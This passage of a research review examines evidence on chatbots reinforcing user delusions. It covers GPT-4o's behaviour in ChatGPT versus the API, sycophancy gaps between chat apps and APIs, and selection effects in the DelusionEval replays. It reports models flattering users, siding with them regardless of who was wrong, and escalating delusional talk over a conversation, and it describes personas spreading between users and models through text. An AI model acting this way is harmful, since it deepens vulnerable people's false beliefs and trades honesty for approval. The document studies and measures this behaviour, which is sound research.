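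Copying can't fully explain the pattern, though. One reader of Lopez's post pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 produced similar spiral themes, although its training data probably ended before the first documented GPT-4o examples. Others found parts of the pattern in much older material, including output from the early Bing chatbot and a Llama 2 text from 2023. Different models may produce these themes because they learned from similar writing. The seeds would then make it easier to bring out themes that the models could already produce.

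The decline in August is ambiguous too. Lopez links it to the retirement of GPT-4o on 7 August, and many users mourned the model as if a friend had died. But forums had been removing the posts for weeks, and GPT-4o was back within days. In a reply to a reader, Lopez also estimated that the number of cases was still rising, but more slowly.

Later reports add little independent evidence. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes what appears to be the same Reddit search, in nearly the same words. *Persona Parasitology* accepts Lopez's description and considers what the biology of parasites would predict about personas that spread from user to user. Lopez's cases are good evidence that such personas existed and could spread between people and models through text, but much weaker evidence about which change to ChatGPT was responsible.

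### The same model in ChatGPT and through the API

ChatGPT adds its own instructions and safety systems to the model, so tests through the API may not show what users get. Kirgis and colleagues measured the difference in October 2025. They ran each of 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania, AI consciousness and similar subjects with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in ChatGPT, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In ChatGPT, research assistants copied the simulated user's messages into the website by hand, using temporary chats, which have no memory.

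Two assistants marked every instance of eight behaviours and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the total strength per turn, averaged over the conversations.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All risky behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy or praise | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
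| All protective behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much better in ChatGPT than through the API. It reinforced delusions about half as much and referred users to help 40 times as often, but it praised them nearly as much. For GPT-5, Kirgis and colleagues describe the reverse, with slightly more risky behaviour in ChatGPT. With 14 conversations in each group, that difference is too small to mean much. It is less than half its standard error, whereas the gap for GPT-4o is about 2.7 times its standard error.

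The gap between the API and ChatGPT versions of GPT-4o also closed as the conversations went on. Through the API, the model reinforced delusions strongly from the first few turns. In ChatGPT, it started more cautiously but got worse, and after turn 15 the two versions were about equal. One assistant noted that GPT-4o recommended professional help in the early turns of a ChatGPT conversation, then "suddenly" began to escalate after about turn 7.

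Kirgis and colleagues list several possible reasons for the difference. ChatGPT may use a different system prompt, extra safety filters, other tools or a differently trained copy of the model. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and there is no sign that the API does this, so some of the "GPT-4o" replies in ChatGPT may have come from a safer model. The experiment can't show which of these reasons apply, but it rules out memory, because the temporary chats had none.

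A later audit found differences in the opposite direction. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical single messages to seven chat products and to the matching models through their APIs between March and May 2026, with memory switched off. One test used 100 pairs of posts about personal disputes, in which the second post reversed who was in the wrong. A model counted as sycophantic if it sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 percentage points more often in the Claude app than through the API, and Gemini 3 Flash, in its fast setting, did so 19 points more often in the Gemini app.

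Wang and colleagues then added publicly circulated copies of the products' system prompts to the API requests. Across all nine of their tests, which also covered knowledge and reasoning, the average gap between product and API fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies don't confirm that a product and its API run the same model. Still, a researcher can't reproduce a product just by pasting in its known instructions, or assume that the product will be safer than the API.

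### Why did GPT-4o do better in the replay?

The same uncertainty affects a comparison in DelusionEval, where 86.2% of the original replies showed delusional behaviour but only 50.3% of GPT-4o's replies did when the conversations were replayed through the API. Selection or the missing memory and system prompt could explain the gap, and Moore and colleagues mention that the original conversations may have used a different version of GPT-4o.

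Selection can have a large effect on the results. The team split the conversations into stretches of 20 messages. For each behaviour, they started with the tenth of stretches where it was most frequent, looking further down the ranking for rare behaviours, and kept the clearest examples. Some of those stretches would have been unusually bad partly by chance, so they would tend to be less bad when replayed.

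Two hypothetical chatbots illustrate how much this could matter. The first endorses delusions in half its replies, regardless of the conversation. If researchers keep only ten-reply stretches in which at least eight replies endorse delusions, they keep about 5% of stretches, with an average rate of 82%. When the same chatbot answers the same messages again, the rate falls back to 50%. The second chatbot endorses delusions in 90% of its replies in a fifth of conversations, and in 10% of its replies in the rest. Researchers using the same rule would keep stretches almost entirely from the high-rate conversations, with an average rate of 92%, and the rate would fall only to 90% when the chatbot answered the same messages again.

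Selection alone therefore produces a drop of 32 points in the first case and 2 points in the second, compared with the real drop of 36 points. In the users' logs, delusional talk tended to persist once it had begun. This suggests that conversations differ in lasting ways, which makes the second case more realistic. If so, selection probably accounts for only part of the drop.

DelusionEval offers a partial check on this because it also selected stretches in which the original chatbot had discouraged harm. Selection should make that good behaviour rarer in the replay too, but it should become more common if the missing parts of the product had made ChatGPT more harmful. The results are mixed. Discouragement of violence fell from 19.1% to 7.2%, while discouragement of self-harm rose from 28.0% to 30.0%. These figures come from only four and six users, so they can't settle the question.

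The model version may matter as much as memory. The replay used a GPT-4o version from November 2024, which predates both the March 2025 update that Lopez suspects and the April update that OpenAI withdrew. Original conversations from after those dates ran on later versions. About a quarter of the original messages had no recorded model, and 8% came from GPT-5 models.

The replay also left out the messages before each stretch. If a longer history affects GPT-4o as it did GPT-5.4, the missing messages could explain a noticeable part of the gap in the longest conversations.

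The remaining possible explanations are the system prompt and memory. The system prompt is less likely, because Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o was safer in ChatGPT than through the API, at least in the early turns. If that had also been true in early 2025, leaving out ChatGPT's instructions would have made the replay look worse than the original, not better. But OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's safety measures by October, so the comparison may not hold for earlier months. Memory remains plausible, since controlled experiments show that stored notes can increase agreement with false claims. But the exported logs don't include what ChatGPT remembered about these users, so replays can't restore it.

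Researchers could measure the effect of selection by replaying stretches of conversation chosen at random. With the same model and the same context, the original and new replies should then show delusional behaviour equally often on average. Any remaining gap would have to come from the model version, the missing history or the rest of the product. Researchers would need a company's help to separate these causes. OpenAI could randomly give some users an older version of the model, some the wider memory, some both and some neither, and then score the replies for inappropriate agreement. It already had the means to run such a test in April 2025, when it gave the new GPT-4o to a small group and recorded how much they liked it.
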